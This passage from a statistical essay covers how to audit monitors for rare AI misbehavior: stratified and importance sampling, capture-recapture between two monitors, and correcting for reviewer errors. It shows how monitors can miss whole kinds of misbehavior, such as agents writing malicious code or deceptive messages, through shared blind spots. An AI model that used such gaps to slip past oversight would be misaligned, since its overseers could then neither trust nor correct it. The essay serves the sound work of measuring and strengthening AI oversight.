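Precision for these flags is 30%. The labels also show that lowering the threshold to flag the top 100,000 conversations would reduce precision to about 399 / 100,000, or 0.4%. Reviewers would then read about 1,000 extra flags for each extra real case.

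Recall is much less certain. If the bottom stratum contains no real cases, recall is 300 / 399, or 75%. But by the rule of three, up to 3 in 1,000 conversations in that stratum, or 29,700, could be real cases. Recall would then be 300 / 30,099, or 1%. The uncertainty in the middle stratum makes little difference by comparison.

The variance formula does not account for this, because p̂ is zero in the bottom stratum and that stratum therefore adds nothing to the variance. The usual 95% interval for recall would run from about 66% to 88%. An audit that finds no correct flags gets a zero-width normal interval for the same reason, but here the failure can hide nearly all the misbehavior.

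Now suppose that one of the 1,000 conversations sampled from the bottom stratum is a real case. It represents 9,900 conversations, so the estimated number of real cases rises from 399 to 10,299. Estimated recall falls from 75% to 2.9% and the estimated base rate rises from about 1 in 25,000 to about 1 in 1,000, while precision stays at 30%. An exact interval for the number of real cases in the bottom stratum runs from about 250 to 55,000, which corresponds to a recall from 46% down to 0.5%.

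In this situation the estimate can be unbiased and still never be close to the truth. If the bottom stratum contains 99 cases, a sample of 1,000 has about a 99% chance of containing none, which gives an estimate of zero, and about a 1% chance of containing one, which gives an estimate of 9,900. These estimates average out to the true value of 99.

To show that recall is at least 50%, reviewers would have to label about 148,000 conversations from the bottom stratum and find no real cases. Wei and colleagues' annotators labeled about 600 Reddit comments an hour. At that speed, the work would take nearly 250 hours, and long transcripts of AI agents would take far longer.

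### How much stratifying saves

*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (Gray, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which stratifying helped to estimate recall much more than precision. The Reserve Bank of Australia uses a language model to score paragraphs from interviews with firms on whether they are about wages. About 7% of the paragraphs score above the threshold of 0.9. Gray and colleagues simulated 400,000 such paragraphs and divided them into ten strata by score. They then compared labelling 600 paragraphs drawn at random with labelling 60 from each stratum, and repeated the comparison 1,000 times.

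Stratified sampling reduced the standard deviation of the recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014, but that of the precision estimate only from 0.045 to 0.036. (The paper's table labels these figures as variances, but their size fits standard deviations.) A simple random sample would need about 3,500 labels to estimate recall as well as the stratified sample did. The precision estimate improved less because it depends only on the labeled flags, which increased only from about 42 to 60.

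The simulation assumed, from spot checks of the real data, that paragraphs scoring below 0.6 are very rarely about wages, which makes the low-scoring strata easy to estimate. Someone running a monitor for rare misbehavior can't make a similar assumption, because the main purpose of the sample is to find out how many low-scoring items are real cases.

The proposal by Wei and colleagues deals with a more adversarial setting. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation, but doesn't define the term. Wei and colleagues argue that it should mean precision and recall, because ordinary accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, can be high even if a system misses most violations. They tested a simple keyword filter on 1.7 million comments from news sites, 5.9% of which were toxic. The filter was nearly 95%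 accurate but caught only 33% of the toxic comments.

Calculating recall required the share of toxic comments among those the filter had let through, which was 4.1%. Estimating this share to within a fifth of its value took 2,247 labels with simple random sampling. With eight equal-sized strata and a pilot sample of 50 comments from each, it took about 940. Ideal strata and allocation would have taken 353, but choosing them would require knowing all the labels in advance.

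These savings are useful, but small compared with the number of labels that rare violations require. For a violation rate of 1 in 1,000, simple random sampling needs about 96,000 labels to reach the same relative accuracy. Using more strata didn't help when violations were rarer, because each stratum had too few pilot labels to estimate its standard deviation.

Wei and colleagues then labeled 400 comments from each of six Reddit forums to estimate how many personal attacks the moderators had missed. If every comment the moderators removed was a personal attack, the moderators' recall was at most about 10% in a politics forum and 84% in a legal-advice forum.

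The confidence intervals in the Reddit study seem much too narrow. In the legal-advice forum, the estimated rate of missed attacks was 1.5%, or 6 of the 400 comments. An exact interval for 6 in 400 is about 0.6% to 3.2%, while the paper gives 1.25% to 1.75%. Stratifying could narrow the exact interval somewhat, but not by that much. With the wider interval, recall for this forum would range from about 70% to 93%, instead of the published 81% to 86%.

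### What large platforms report

The EU has since adopted part of this approach. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires platforms to report the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated moderation, and how they calculated them. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the results from the first reports, which cover the second half of 2025.

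| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

All the precision figures are fairly high, but recall ranges from almost nothing to almost perfect. Differences this large probably reflect different definitions as well as different performance. The regulation calls for recall "for automatically removed content", an odd phrase, since the cases that lower recall are those the system didn't remove.

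Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, note that a platform could still base its accuracy figure on appeals, by counting each decision as correct unless someone successfully appealed it. It could then raise its reported accuracy by granting fewer appeals.

Several platforms also measure prevalence, usually as the share of all views that went to violating content. Facebook (2021) reported that its systems found over 97% of the hate speech it removed before any user reported it, up from 23.6% when it began publishing the figure. The company acknowledged that this rate doesn't show what the systems missed, so it treats prevalence as the more important measure. Facebook (2019) explained that it samples views instead of posts, so a post seen a million times is a million times more likely to be sampled than one seen once.

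YouTube samples thousands of views a day from the five strata described above, and trained reviewers label them. For the first quarter of 2021, YouTube estimated that 0.18% of views were of violating videos, with a margin of error of 0.01 percentage points. Barnett judged the method sound, but did not have access to the underlying data and did not assess the quality of the reviewers' labels. At Pinterest, a language model does most of the labeling. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes daily samples of 10,000 to 100,000 items for each policy area, drawn with the unequal weights explained in the next section.

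These programs show that continuous sampling of all traffic is practical when violations make up about 1 in 500 views, but it would reveal much less about the rarest AI misbehavior. At 4,000 labels a day, a company would collect about 364,000 in a quarter. If the base rate were 1 in a million, a simple random sample of that size would have about a 70% chance of containing no real cases. In that case, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the base rate at about 8 in a million.

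Prevalence in views also can't simply be combined with a count of removed posts to calculate recall, because the units differ. The same problem arises if an AI monitor flags whole agent runs but reviewers sample single actions.

### The elusion test

Lawyers face a similar sampling problem when software sorts the documents in a lawsuit into those that may be relevant and those to set aside. In an elusion test, reviewers read a random sample of the documents set aside. The elusion rate is the share of these that turn out to be relevant, and it leads to an estimate of recall:

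recall = relevant documents found / (relevant documents found + elusion rate × documents set aside)

Suppose the software selects 10,000 of a million documents, and 5,000 of the selected documents are relevant. If reviewers find that 0.5% of the other 990,000 are also relevant (the elusion rate), the software has missed about 5,000 relevant documents and its recall is about 50%.

An elusion rate can be even more misleading when misbehavior is rare. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a monitor that never flagged anything would have an elusion rate of 0.01% and a recall of zero. The bottom stratum in the worked example would pass a test requiring an elusion rate below 0.3%, even though recall could be as low as 1%. A more useful test would limit the number of missed cases relative to the number the monitor caught.

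### Checking mostly flagged items

Reviewers often check every flag but only a few unflagged items. Pooling all the labels as though they came from one random sample makes recall look too high. Medical researchers call this verification bias. Patients with a positive test are more likely to have the follow-up procedure that confirms the diagnosis, so a study of confirmed diagnoses contains too few of the cases the test missed. Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983.

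The monitor in the first section caught 900 of 1,000 real cases and flagged 1% of benign items. Suppose reviewers check all its flags and a random 5% of everything else. They will find the 900 cases it caught but only about 5 of the 100 it missed, so the pooled labels give a recall of 99.4% instead of 90%. The false-positive rate appears to be about 17% instead of 1%, because the pooled labels include all the false alarms but only about 5% of the benign items that the monitor correctly passed.

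The correction weights each label by the inverse of the share of items that reviewers checked. Each missed case in the sample counts as 20, which brings the estimate back to 100 missed cases and 90% recall. When items are grouped only by the monitor's result, this is the stratified estimator with two strata, flagged and unflagged.

The correction assumes that reviewers chose the unflagged items without regard to whether they were real cases. If users' complaints had led reviewers to 50 of the 100 missed cases, weighting each of those 50 by 20 would give an estimate of 1,000 missed cases and a recall of 47%.

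Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, propose using complaints to set a limit on recall instead of estimating it. Every confirmed complaint about an item the monitor passed is a missed case, however reviewers came across it, so

recall ≤ cases caught / (cases caught + confirmed misses)

If the monitor caught 300 cases and users reported another 100 that it missed, recall is at most 75%. When fewer users complain, the limit is looser but still valid. Both counts must cover the same traffic, the monitor's count must include every case it caught, and the owner should discount complaints that reviewers may have confirmed by mistake. A lack of complaints doesn't show that recall is high. The paper is theoretical, so it doesn't show how tight such limits would be in practice.

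### Capture-recapture with two monitors

Biologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many of a second catch have marks. The same method, capture-recapture, can estimate the number of real cases from the overlap between two monitors. If monitor A catches a real cases, monitor B catches b, and both catch m of the same ones, then

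total real cases ≈ a × b / m

Suppose monitor A catches a = 300 cases of misbehavior, monitor B catches b = 200, and m = 120 of these cases are caught by both. A therefore caught 60% of B's cases. If the monitors' successes are independent, A's recall is also about 60%, and the total number of cases is about 300 / 0.6 = 500. The standard error of this total, √(a × b × (a − m) × (b − m) / m³), is about 22, so the 95% interval runs from about 456 to 544. Reviewers label only the items that either monitor flags, so this method requires much less labeling than sampling all traffic.

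This estimate can be badly wrong if the monitors share blind spots. Suppose there are 2,000 cases, and 1,500 of them use a method that neither monitor can detect. Among the other 500, A catches 60% and B catches 40%, independently. The counts would again be 300, 200 and 120, and the estimate would again be 500. But A's true recall would be 15%, and the narrow confidence interval would not account for the 1,500 undetectable cases.

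Less extreme overlap in the cases the monitors catch easily causes a smaller error in the same direction. Agarwal and colleagues reject using capture-recapture to combine moderation audits with user appeals because an obviously wrong removal is more likely both to fail an audit and to prompt an appeal. Two monitors built on similar language models, or improved with the same planted cases, would probably also miss the same kinds of cases. It is then safer to treat the estimated number of real cases as a minimum and the estimated recall as a maximum.

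The formula can also overestimate the total. It will do so if one monitor is better at catching malicious code and the other at catching deceptive messages, because they will catch few of the same cases. Small counts also make the estimate unstable. When A catches three cases and B catches two, the estimated total is 3 if A also caught both of B's cases, 6 if it caught one, and infinite if it caught neither.

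A random sample of all traffic could replace the second monitor, because it is independent of the first monitor by design. The share of the sample's real cases that the first monitor flagged directly estimates that monitor's recall. But the sample must contain enough real cases, which brings back the labeling problem described in the first section.

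## Evidence from importance sampling

Stratified sampling gives every item in a stratum the same chance of selection, while importance sampling gives each item its own chance, usually higher for items with higher monitor scores. The owner then weights each label by the inverse of that chance, so that oversampling suspicious items doesn't inflate the estimate. Liu (2019) explains in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* how Google used variants of this method to estimate the share of YouTube videos that broke its rules. Owen (2018) notes in the lecture slides *Monte Carlo* that the method can make an intractable problem easy, but can also give an estimate with infinite variance.

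### The weighted estimator

Suppose the owner makes n draws from N items, and each draw picks item i with chance q_i. These chances make up the sampling plan. A simple random draw would pick the item with chance 1/N, so the item's weight is

w_i = (1 / N) / q_i

Let y_i be 1 if the item is a real case and 0 if it is benign. The estimate is the average of weight times label over the n draws:

base rate ≈ (1 / n) × Σ w_i y_i

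The expected value of a single draw is the sum, over all N items, of chance times weight times label. The chances cancel:

Σ q_i × (1 / N) / q_i × y_i = (1 / N) × Σ y_i

The right-hand side is the true base rate, so the estimate is unbiased as long as every real case has some chance of being selected.

For example, suppose two of ten items have high scores and eight have low scores, and exactly one item in each group is a real case. Each draw has a 30% chance of picking each high-scoring item and a 5% chance of picking each low-scoring item, so the weights are 1/3 and 2. A single draw therefore has a 30% chance of giving an estimate of 1/3 and a 5% chance of giving an estimate of 2, and otherwise gives zero. The average estimate is 0.3 × 1/3 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.2, which is the true base rate. Without the weights, it would be 0.35.

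This plan still has a higher variance than a simple random sample, 0.19 per draw compared with 0.16, because the low-scoring real case is unlikely to be drawn and has a large weight. If both high-scoring items were the real cases, the variance would be only 0.027. Importance sampling therefore saves labels only if the scores predict well which items are real cases.

The formula is the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator (1943), which assumes independent draws, so the same item can be drawn twice. For sampling without replacement, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator (1952) weights each item by the inverse of its probability of being in the sample. Dobi and colleagues point to a way of drawing such a sample from a live stream by giving each item a random key as it arrives.

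### Precision as a ratio

Precision is the share of items that are both flagged and real, divided by the share that are flagged. Both shares are averages, so the owner can estimate each with weights. If f_i is 1 for a flagged item and 0 otherwise,

precision ≈ Σ w_i f_i y_i / Σ w_i f_i

The earlier audit example had 2,000 flags. Among the 200 with the highest scores, 42 were real cases, and among the other 1,800 only 18 were, so precision was 3%. Suppose the owner makes 200 draws, with an even chance of drawing from either group. The top group has 10% of the flags and gets 50% of the draws, so its weight is 0.2. The weight for the other group is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. In a typical sample, reviewers find 21 real cases among 100 high-scoring flags and one among 100 others:

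(21 × 0.2 + 1 × 1.8) / (100 × 0.2 + 100 × 1.8) = 6 / 200 = 3%

A ratio of two unbiased averages isn't unbiased. Suppose that every flag in the top tenth is real and no other flag is, so precision is 10%, and the owner makes two draws with the same plan. A quarter of the time, both draws come from the top group and the estimate is 100%. Half the time, one comes from each group and the estimate is 0.2 / 2 = 10%. The rest of the time, neither comes from the top group and the estimate is zero. The average estimate is 30%, three times the true value. The bias shrinks quickly with more draws, to about 2 percentage points with 10 and 0.1 with 100.

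The owner can avoid this bias when estimating precision by dividing by the actual number of flags in the log. This can also reduce the variance when real cases tend to have small weights, as they do under a good sampling plan. The owner can't do the same for recall, because nobody knows the total number of real cases.

To get a standard error for the ratio, statisticians use the delta method, which treats the ratio as a straight line near the true values of its two averages. The result is

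standard error ≈ √(Σ w_i² f_i (y_i − p̂)²) / Σ w_i f_i

where p̂ is the estimated precision. In the example this gives 1.0 percentage point and a 95% interval of about 1% to 5%. A simple random sample of flags would need about 280 labels to do as well as these 200.

Nearly three quarters of the estimated variance comes from the single real case with a weight of 1.8. About 37% of samples like this one would contain no such case, and the estimate from those samples would be 2.1% with a standard error of only 0.5 points.

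As with simple audits, the normal interval is unreliable with so few real cases. *Confidence Intervals for Rate Estimation with Importance Sampling in Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for rare driving events at Waymo. It uses a compound Poisson model, which treats both the number of events and the weight of each one as random.

### Where to spend the labels

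Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues (2021), in *Low-Shot Validation*, build on a formula that Sawade and colleagues derived in 2010 for the plan with the smallest variance in large samples. Let p be the chance that a particular item is a real case and G the monitor's precision. To estimate precision, the best chance of selection is proportional to

√(p(1 − G)² + (1 − p)G²) for flagged items, and zero for unflagged items

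Marchant and Rubinstein's more general formula also gives unflagged items zero chance of being sampled, because such items appear in neither the numerator nor the denominator of precision. If the scores don't help predict which flags are correct, p equals G for every flag, and the best plan is a simple random audit in which every flag has the same chance of being sampled.

The possible gain also depends on precision. If the owner knew every label in advance, the ratio estimator's variance would be 4G²(1 − G)² / n under the best plan, compared with G(1 − G) / n for a random sample of flags. The largest possible gain is the second variance divided by the first, or 1 / [4G(1 − G)].

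| True precision | Largest possible gain |
|---:|---:|
| 50% | none |
| 10% | 2.8 times |
| 3% | 8.6 times |
| 1% | 25 times |
| 0.01% | 2,500 times |

Using the known number of flags as the denominator removes this ceiling in theory, but only for scores that already pick out nearly all the real cases.

Actual gains are smaller. In the example with 2,000 flags, the best plan takes about a third of its draws from the top tenth, and 200 labels are then about as informative as 315 from a random sample. Suppose instead that a broad first-stage monitor raises a million flags, of which 100 are real, and that 90 of those 100 are among the 1,000 flags ranked highest by a second score. Estimating precision to within half its value takes about 154,000 labels with a random sample and 18,000 draws with the best plan. If 99 of the 100 were in the top 1,000, the best plan would need about 2,700 draws.

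Recall depends on the unflagged items too. The optimal probability of selecting an item is proportional to √p × (1 − recall) if it is flagged and √p × recall if it is unflagged. At 90% recall, an unflagged item is therefore nine times as likely to be selected as an equally suspicious flagged one. Marchant and Rubinstein calculated the smallest possible variance for an estimate of recall, again assuming perfect knowledge of the labels. With that variance, 13 labels would give a standard error of 5 points at 90% recall, compared with 36 million random labels at a base rate of 1 in a million. No real sampling plan could come close to 13 labels, but the calculation shows why importance sampling is more attractive for estimating recall than for estimating precision at one threshold.

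Importance sampling also suits a precision-recall curve, which shows precision and recall at every threshold and so needs labels from a wide range of scores. Marchant and Rubinstein estimated such curves 100 times, with 5,000 labels each time, for software that looks for duplicate product records. The curves from importance sampling stayed close to the true one, while those from random sampling varied so much that Marchant and Rubinstein call them essentially useless.

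### Tests on classifiers

The best plan depends on p and G, which are unknown, so Marchant and Rubinstein learn them during the audit:

1. Use the classifier's scores as a first guess at each item's chance of being a real case.
2. Calculate the best plan for that guess, keeping every relevant item's chance above zero.
3. Draw a batch, have reviewers label it, and record each item's weight under the plan in force at the time.
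4. Update the guess. The method groups items with similar scores in a tree, so that one label also changes the guess for its neighbors.
5. Repeat until the labels run out, then put all the weighted labels into the ratio.

Later draws depend on earlier labels, so the usual theory for independent samples doesn't apply. Marchant and Rubinstein proved a central limit theorem for this case. If the sampling plan stabilizes and the importance weights don't become too extreme, the error is approximately normal in large samples and shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of labels.

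The method was tested on seven pools of 20,000 to 676,000 items, covering duplicate records, insurance claims, credit card fraud and the sentiment of tweets. In the pool where real cases were rarest, they made up about 1 in 3,400 items. After 2,000 labels, the method had the lowest or joint-lowest error on six of the pools when estimating the F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall. On one pool with about 50 real cases among 54,000 items, random sampling and stratified sampling with proportional allocation both had at least ten times the mean squared error of the importance sampling methods. Adapting the sampling plan helped little when the original scores were already accurate, and random sampling was competitive on pools where real cases were common.

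Poms and colleagues focused on estimates made with far fewer labels. Their method also alternates between labeling and updating, but it uses each batch to recalibrate the scores, because a classifier's predicted probabilities are often badly wrong for rare categories. They treated 1,000 image categories as separate detection tasks, with each category appearing in about 0.1% of images. With fewer than 100 labels per category, the mean squared error of the estimated F1 score was below 0.01, so the typical error was under 0.1. As few as 100 labels could reduce the variance to 0.005, while labeling 50,000 randomly chosen images still left a variance of 0.003.

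To avoid labeling many benign items, Poms and colleagues sample only from the highest-scoring part of the pool, which starts at a few times the number of flags and widens with each batch. They accept that this can undersample missed cases, but found that the lower variance far outweighed the slight bias. Most real cases in their image data had high scores. This shortcut would be risky for a monitor because it may fail to detect a whole kind of misbehavior, and any such case outside the sampled range has no chance of selection.

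The labels could be reused across models. A sample chosen for one image model could estimate the F1 scores of two others with at most twice the mean squared error of samples chosen for those models. An owner who replaces a monitor with a similar one may therefore not need to label a new sample.

*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026), an Amazon study, combines importance sampling with stratification. It allocates labels to strata in proportion to their size and uses importance sampling to choose which items to label within each. All the labeling happens in one batch, with no updating. The study measured relative efficiency, which is the mean squared error of random sampling divided by that of the combined method, so a value of 2 means the combined method halves that error.

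| Dataset | Error rate | Labels | Strata only | Importance sampling only | Combined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Proprietary data | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Handwritten digits (smaller set) | 3.78% | 80 | not given | 3.44 | 2.20 |
| Credit default | 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |

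On the breast cancer data, importance sampling alone had an efficiency of 0.92, slightly below random sampling's 1, but with a standard error of 0.07 there may be no real difference. Adding strata raised the efficiency to 1.65. On the smaller set of digits, importance sampling did better without them. According to Marsigli and Lopez de Haro's theorems, the advantage of the combination depends on how well the scores and strata match the errors, which an owner can't check without labels. On MNIST, Marchant and Rubinstein's adaptive method beat the combination, with an efficiency of 10.3.

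The study's efficiency figures are weak evidence about extremely rare misbehavior. The study estimated how often a classifier is wrong, a simpler quantity than precision or recall, and the error rates ranged from 0.44% to almost 19%. Even at 0.44%, a random sample of 500 contains about two errors on average. At a base rate of 1 in a million, a sample of that size would almost certainly contain no real cases.

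### Sampling a model's own outputs

Importance sampling can also estimate how often a model misbehaves, which supplies a base rate for the precision formula. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to a particular query. They calculate a vector from the average difference between harmful and harmless examples, then add it to the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version. They sample answers from the unsafe version and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version.

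An answer's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens, so small differences compound. A 2% difference per token in the same direction becomes a factor of about 20,000 over 500 tokens. To limit this, Angell and colleagues mix the original model's probabilities into the unsafe version's and return to the original model after the first part of the answer.

Angell and colleagues tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 random attempts at each. Importance sampling matched brute-force estimates while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000. The comparison is weak for probabilities that low, because 10,000 brute-force samples would contain about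 one harmful answer. They also used their estimates in extreme-value forecasts like those described earlier.

A later comparison, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026), was less favorable. It applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples per run. Compared with brute-force rates, the method's average estimate was 31% too low for a disinformation request, 44% too low for one about hate or harassment, and 129% too high for one about illegal goods. The last estimate was based on the equivalent of one harmful answer per run. Liu and colleagues were promoting a competing method and averaged only five runs, but the brute-force rates were 0.25% to 3.8%, which are much easier to estimate than 1 in 10,000.

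Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of much rarer events in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* by retraining a copy of the model to make the event common. For the appearance of particular tokens with probabilities from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a billion, they report an average efficiency gain of over 800 times, even after accounting for training. On the small model GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, the estimates for such events were off by a factor of about 16 or less in 95% of runs. The presence of a token is much easier to define and search for than serious misbehavior, so the gain may not carry over.

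Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, use extrapolation instead of importance weights. They blend a model with a less safe version of it, measure how often several blends comply with a harmful request, and extrapolate to the original model. This method was better than importance sampling at distinguishing requests the model sometimes complies with from those it never complies with. However, their importance sampling drew directly from the less safe version, without the mixing and switching that Angell and colleagues use.

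### When a few weights dominate

Suppose 999 of 1,000 labels have a weight of 0.5 and one has a weight of 500. That one label accounts for half the total weight, and the estimate depends mainly on whether it is a real case. The usual warning sign is the effective sample size, which *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) describes as a classic diagnostic:

effective sample size = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

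The effective sample size equals the number of labels if all the weights are equal, and falls towards 1 as a single weight comes to make up nearly all of the total. Here it is about 4.

The effective sample size can mislead in either direction, because it ignores the labels. *A principled stopping rule for importance sampling* (2021) criticizes it for leaving out the quantity being estimated. In the example with 2,000 flags, the 200 labels have an effective sample size of 122, yet they estimate precision as accurately as 280 random labels would. Applying the formula to the real cases alone is more informative. The 22 real cases in that sample have an effective size of about 9.

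A common remedy is clipping, which reduces every weight above some limit to that limit. This makes the estimate more stable but biases it. If the owner clips the weights in the example at 0.6, the low-scoring real case counts for a third as much as it should. Dividing by the known number of flags then gives a precision of 2.4%, while dividing by the sum of the clipped weights gives 6%. More labels wouldn't bring either figure closer to the true 3%. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) proposes replacing the largest weights with values from a smooth curve fitted to them, which also makes estimates more stable but adds some bias.

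### Real cases the plan almost never reaches

The most dangerous errors leave no large weights in the sample. Suppose the owner of the 2,000 flags trusts the scores and puts 95% of the 200 draws on the top 200 flags. Reviewers find about 40 real cases, nearly twice as many as with the even split. But only about 10 draws come from the other 1,800 flags, and there is a 90% chance that none is a real case. If none is, the estimate is 2.1%, and with the known number of flags as the denominator, the 95% interval runs from about 1.5% to 2.7%, which excludes the true precision of 3%.

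In the remaining 10% of audits, reviewers find a low-scoring real case with a weight of 18, and the estimate rises to 11% or more. The plan's true standard error is about 2.9 points, nearly ten times the standard error estimated from a typical sample.

Yang and colleagues split the variance into two parts that explain this result. One depends on how rarely the plan finds real cases, which the owner can see in the sample. The other depends on how unevenly the plan covers the different kinds of real case, which the owner can't measure from a sample that contains none of the neglected kind. In a toy example, most of their samples missed the neglected region and therefore badly underestimated the unevenness.

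*Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) describes the same problem in general terms. A sample can contain many real cases with moderate weights and a well-behaved variance, yet give an estimate that is much too low. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) proves that a small estimated variance is necessary but not sufficient for an accurate estimate. A rule that stops sampling once the estimated variance is small will probably stop by a fixed sample size, even when an accurate estimate needs exponentially more samples.

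For recall, the sparsely sampled region can be almost all the traffic. In the earlier example with 10 million conversations, recall was 75% if the low-scoring conversations contained no real cases. Suppose they contain 1,000, which lowers recall to 21%, and the owner takes 99% of 10,000 draws from the 100,000 highest-scoring conversations. The remaining 100 or so draws have about a 1% chance of finding any of the 1,000 cases, so the recall estimate will nearly always be around 75%.

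With strata, the owner would see that 100 labels represented 9.9 million conversations. Such sparse labeling is easier to overlook when every item has its own chance of selection. To reveal it, the owner can group the labeled items by their chance of selection and apply the rule of three to any group without real cases.

Changing the definition of misbehavior after sampling can create a neglected region. Liu and colleagues used Angell and colleagues' method to estimate how often a small model wrote toxic stories, and the estimate was within about 3% of the brute-force figure. When they lowered the threshold for toxicity and reused the same samples, the estimate was 58% too low, because the unsafe version of the model seldom wrote the milder stories that now counted. A company could make the same mistake if it broadened its definition of misuse and reused the samples from an old audit.

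### Mixing in a random sample

The standard defense is to choose some of the items completely at random. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, showed that this puts a limit on the weights. If a share δ of the draws is random, each item's chance of selection becomes

(1 − δ) × q_i + δ / N

Each item's probability of being drawn is at least δ / N, where δ is the share of random draws and N is the number of items, so no weight can exceed 1 / δ. If 20% of draws are random, the limit is 5. Marchant and Rubinstein suggest the same mixture for people who expect to reuse their labels for another measure.

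In the plan that put 95% of its draws on the top 200 flags, making 20% of the draws uniformly at random from all flags would cut the largest weight from 18 to about 4 and the true standard error from 2.9 points to 1.4. A simple random sample would still do slightly better, at 1.2 points, because the original plan was so poor. If the original plan is already good, the uniform draws do little harm. Every flag keeps at least 80% of its original chance of being drawn, so the owner needs at most about 25% more draws for the same accuracy.

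The protection is much weaker for recall when real cases are extremely rare. If 2,000 of the 10,000 draws from the 10 million conversations were random, they would still probably miss all 1,000 of the low-scoring real cases. If they did, the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound of about 15,000 such cases.

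## Errors in the labels from human reviewers and model judges

All the estimates so far treat the reviewers' labels as correct. But reviewers make mistakes, and when nearly everything they read is benign, even a low error rate can result in more benign items mislabeled as misbehavior than real cases.

Suppose 10% of a monitor's flags are correct. A reviewer recognizes 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirms 5% of the benign ones. Out of 1,000 flags, the reviewer confirms 90 of the 100 real cases and 45 of the 900 benign items, so the audit reports a precision of 13.5%. The same reviewer would distort other values like this:

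| True precision | Average reported precision |
|---:|---:|
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 10% | 13.5% |
| 1% | 5.9% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% |

The reported precision stays near 5% however low the monitor's true precision is. Labeling more flags only narrows the interval around the wrong value. If true precision is 1%, an audit of 5,000 flags will typically give an interval of about 5.2% to 6.5%.

The effect is much worse in a random sample of all traffic. At a base rate of 1 in a million, a reviewer who mislabels 1% of benign items as misbehavior produces about 10,000 false cases for each real one. The monitor correctly passes most of these items, but each one it passes is counted as a miss. A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would appear to have a recall of about 1%, if its mistakes are unrelated to the reviewer's.

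Stratified samples have the same weakness. In the earlier example with 10 million conversations, finding one real case among the 1,000 sampled from the bottom stratum cut estimated recall from 75% to 2.9%, and one benign conversation wrongly labeled as misbehavior would do the same. A reviewer who mislabels only 1 in 1,000 benign conversations has a 63% chance of making at least one such mistake in that sample.

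### Correcting for the reviewer's error rates

The Rogan–Gladen formula from earlier can correct for these mistakes, with the reviewer in place of the monitor. If s is the share of real cases that the reviewer recognizes and f the share of benign items that the reviewer wrongly confirms, then

precision = (reported precision − f) / (s − f)

In the first example this gives (13.5% − 5%) / (90% − 5%), or 10%.

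To estimate s and f, the owner needs some items with more reliable labels, perhaps from senior reviewers who spend much longer on each one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that includes the uncertainty from this step. They wrote it for model judges checked against people, but the mathematics is the same for ordinary reviewers checked against better ones. If the audit covers n flags and the check covers m₀ benign items and m₁ real cases, the variance of the corrected precision is approximately

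[reported × (1 − reported) / n + (1 − precision)² × f(1 − f) / m₀ + precision² × s(1 − s) / m₁] / (s − f)²

Suppose the reviewer confirms 27 of 200 flags (13.5%). If the owner knows that s is exactly 90% and f is exactly 5%, applying the correction to both ends of Wilson's interval gives a precision of about 5% to 16%. If the owner instead estimates s and f from a check in which the reviewer recognized 18 of 20 real cases and wrongly confirmed 2 of 40 benign items, Lee and colleagues' interval runs from zero to about 19%. Checking 400 benign items instead of 40, with the same error rate, would narrow it to about 5% to 18%.

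Most of the extra uncertainty comes from f, because most flags are benign. Lee and colleagues suggest a small pilot, such as ten benign items and ten real cases, to decide how to divide the remaining checks between the two. In this example, the best split is six or seven benign items for each real case. Lower precision requires a much more accurate estimate of f. At a true precision of 1%, reducing the standard error from f alone to half a percentage point takes about 2,600 benign items.

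The correction can also make an estimate worse. The corrected estimate's variance grows with 1 / (s − f)², so it becomes unstable when the reviewer can barely tell real cases from benign ones. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that epidemiologists have known since at least 2003 that the corrected estimate can have a larger mean squared error than the uncorrected one.

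Fiedler also warns against measuring error rates once and reusing them. In one test, Mistral Large judged two other models' answers to biology questions, and s − f was 0.38 for one model's answers but only 0.09 for the other's. In one of the two subjects in Fiedler's case study, using the same error rates for both models gave a confidently negative estimate of the difference in their accuracy, although the true difference was positive.

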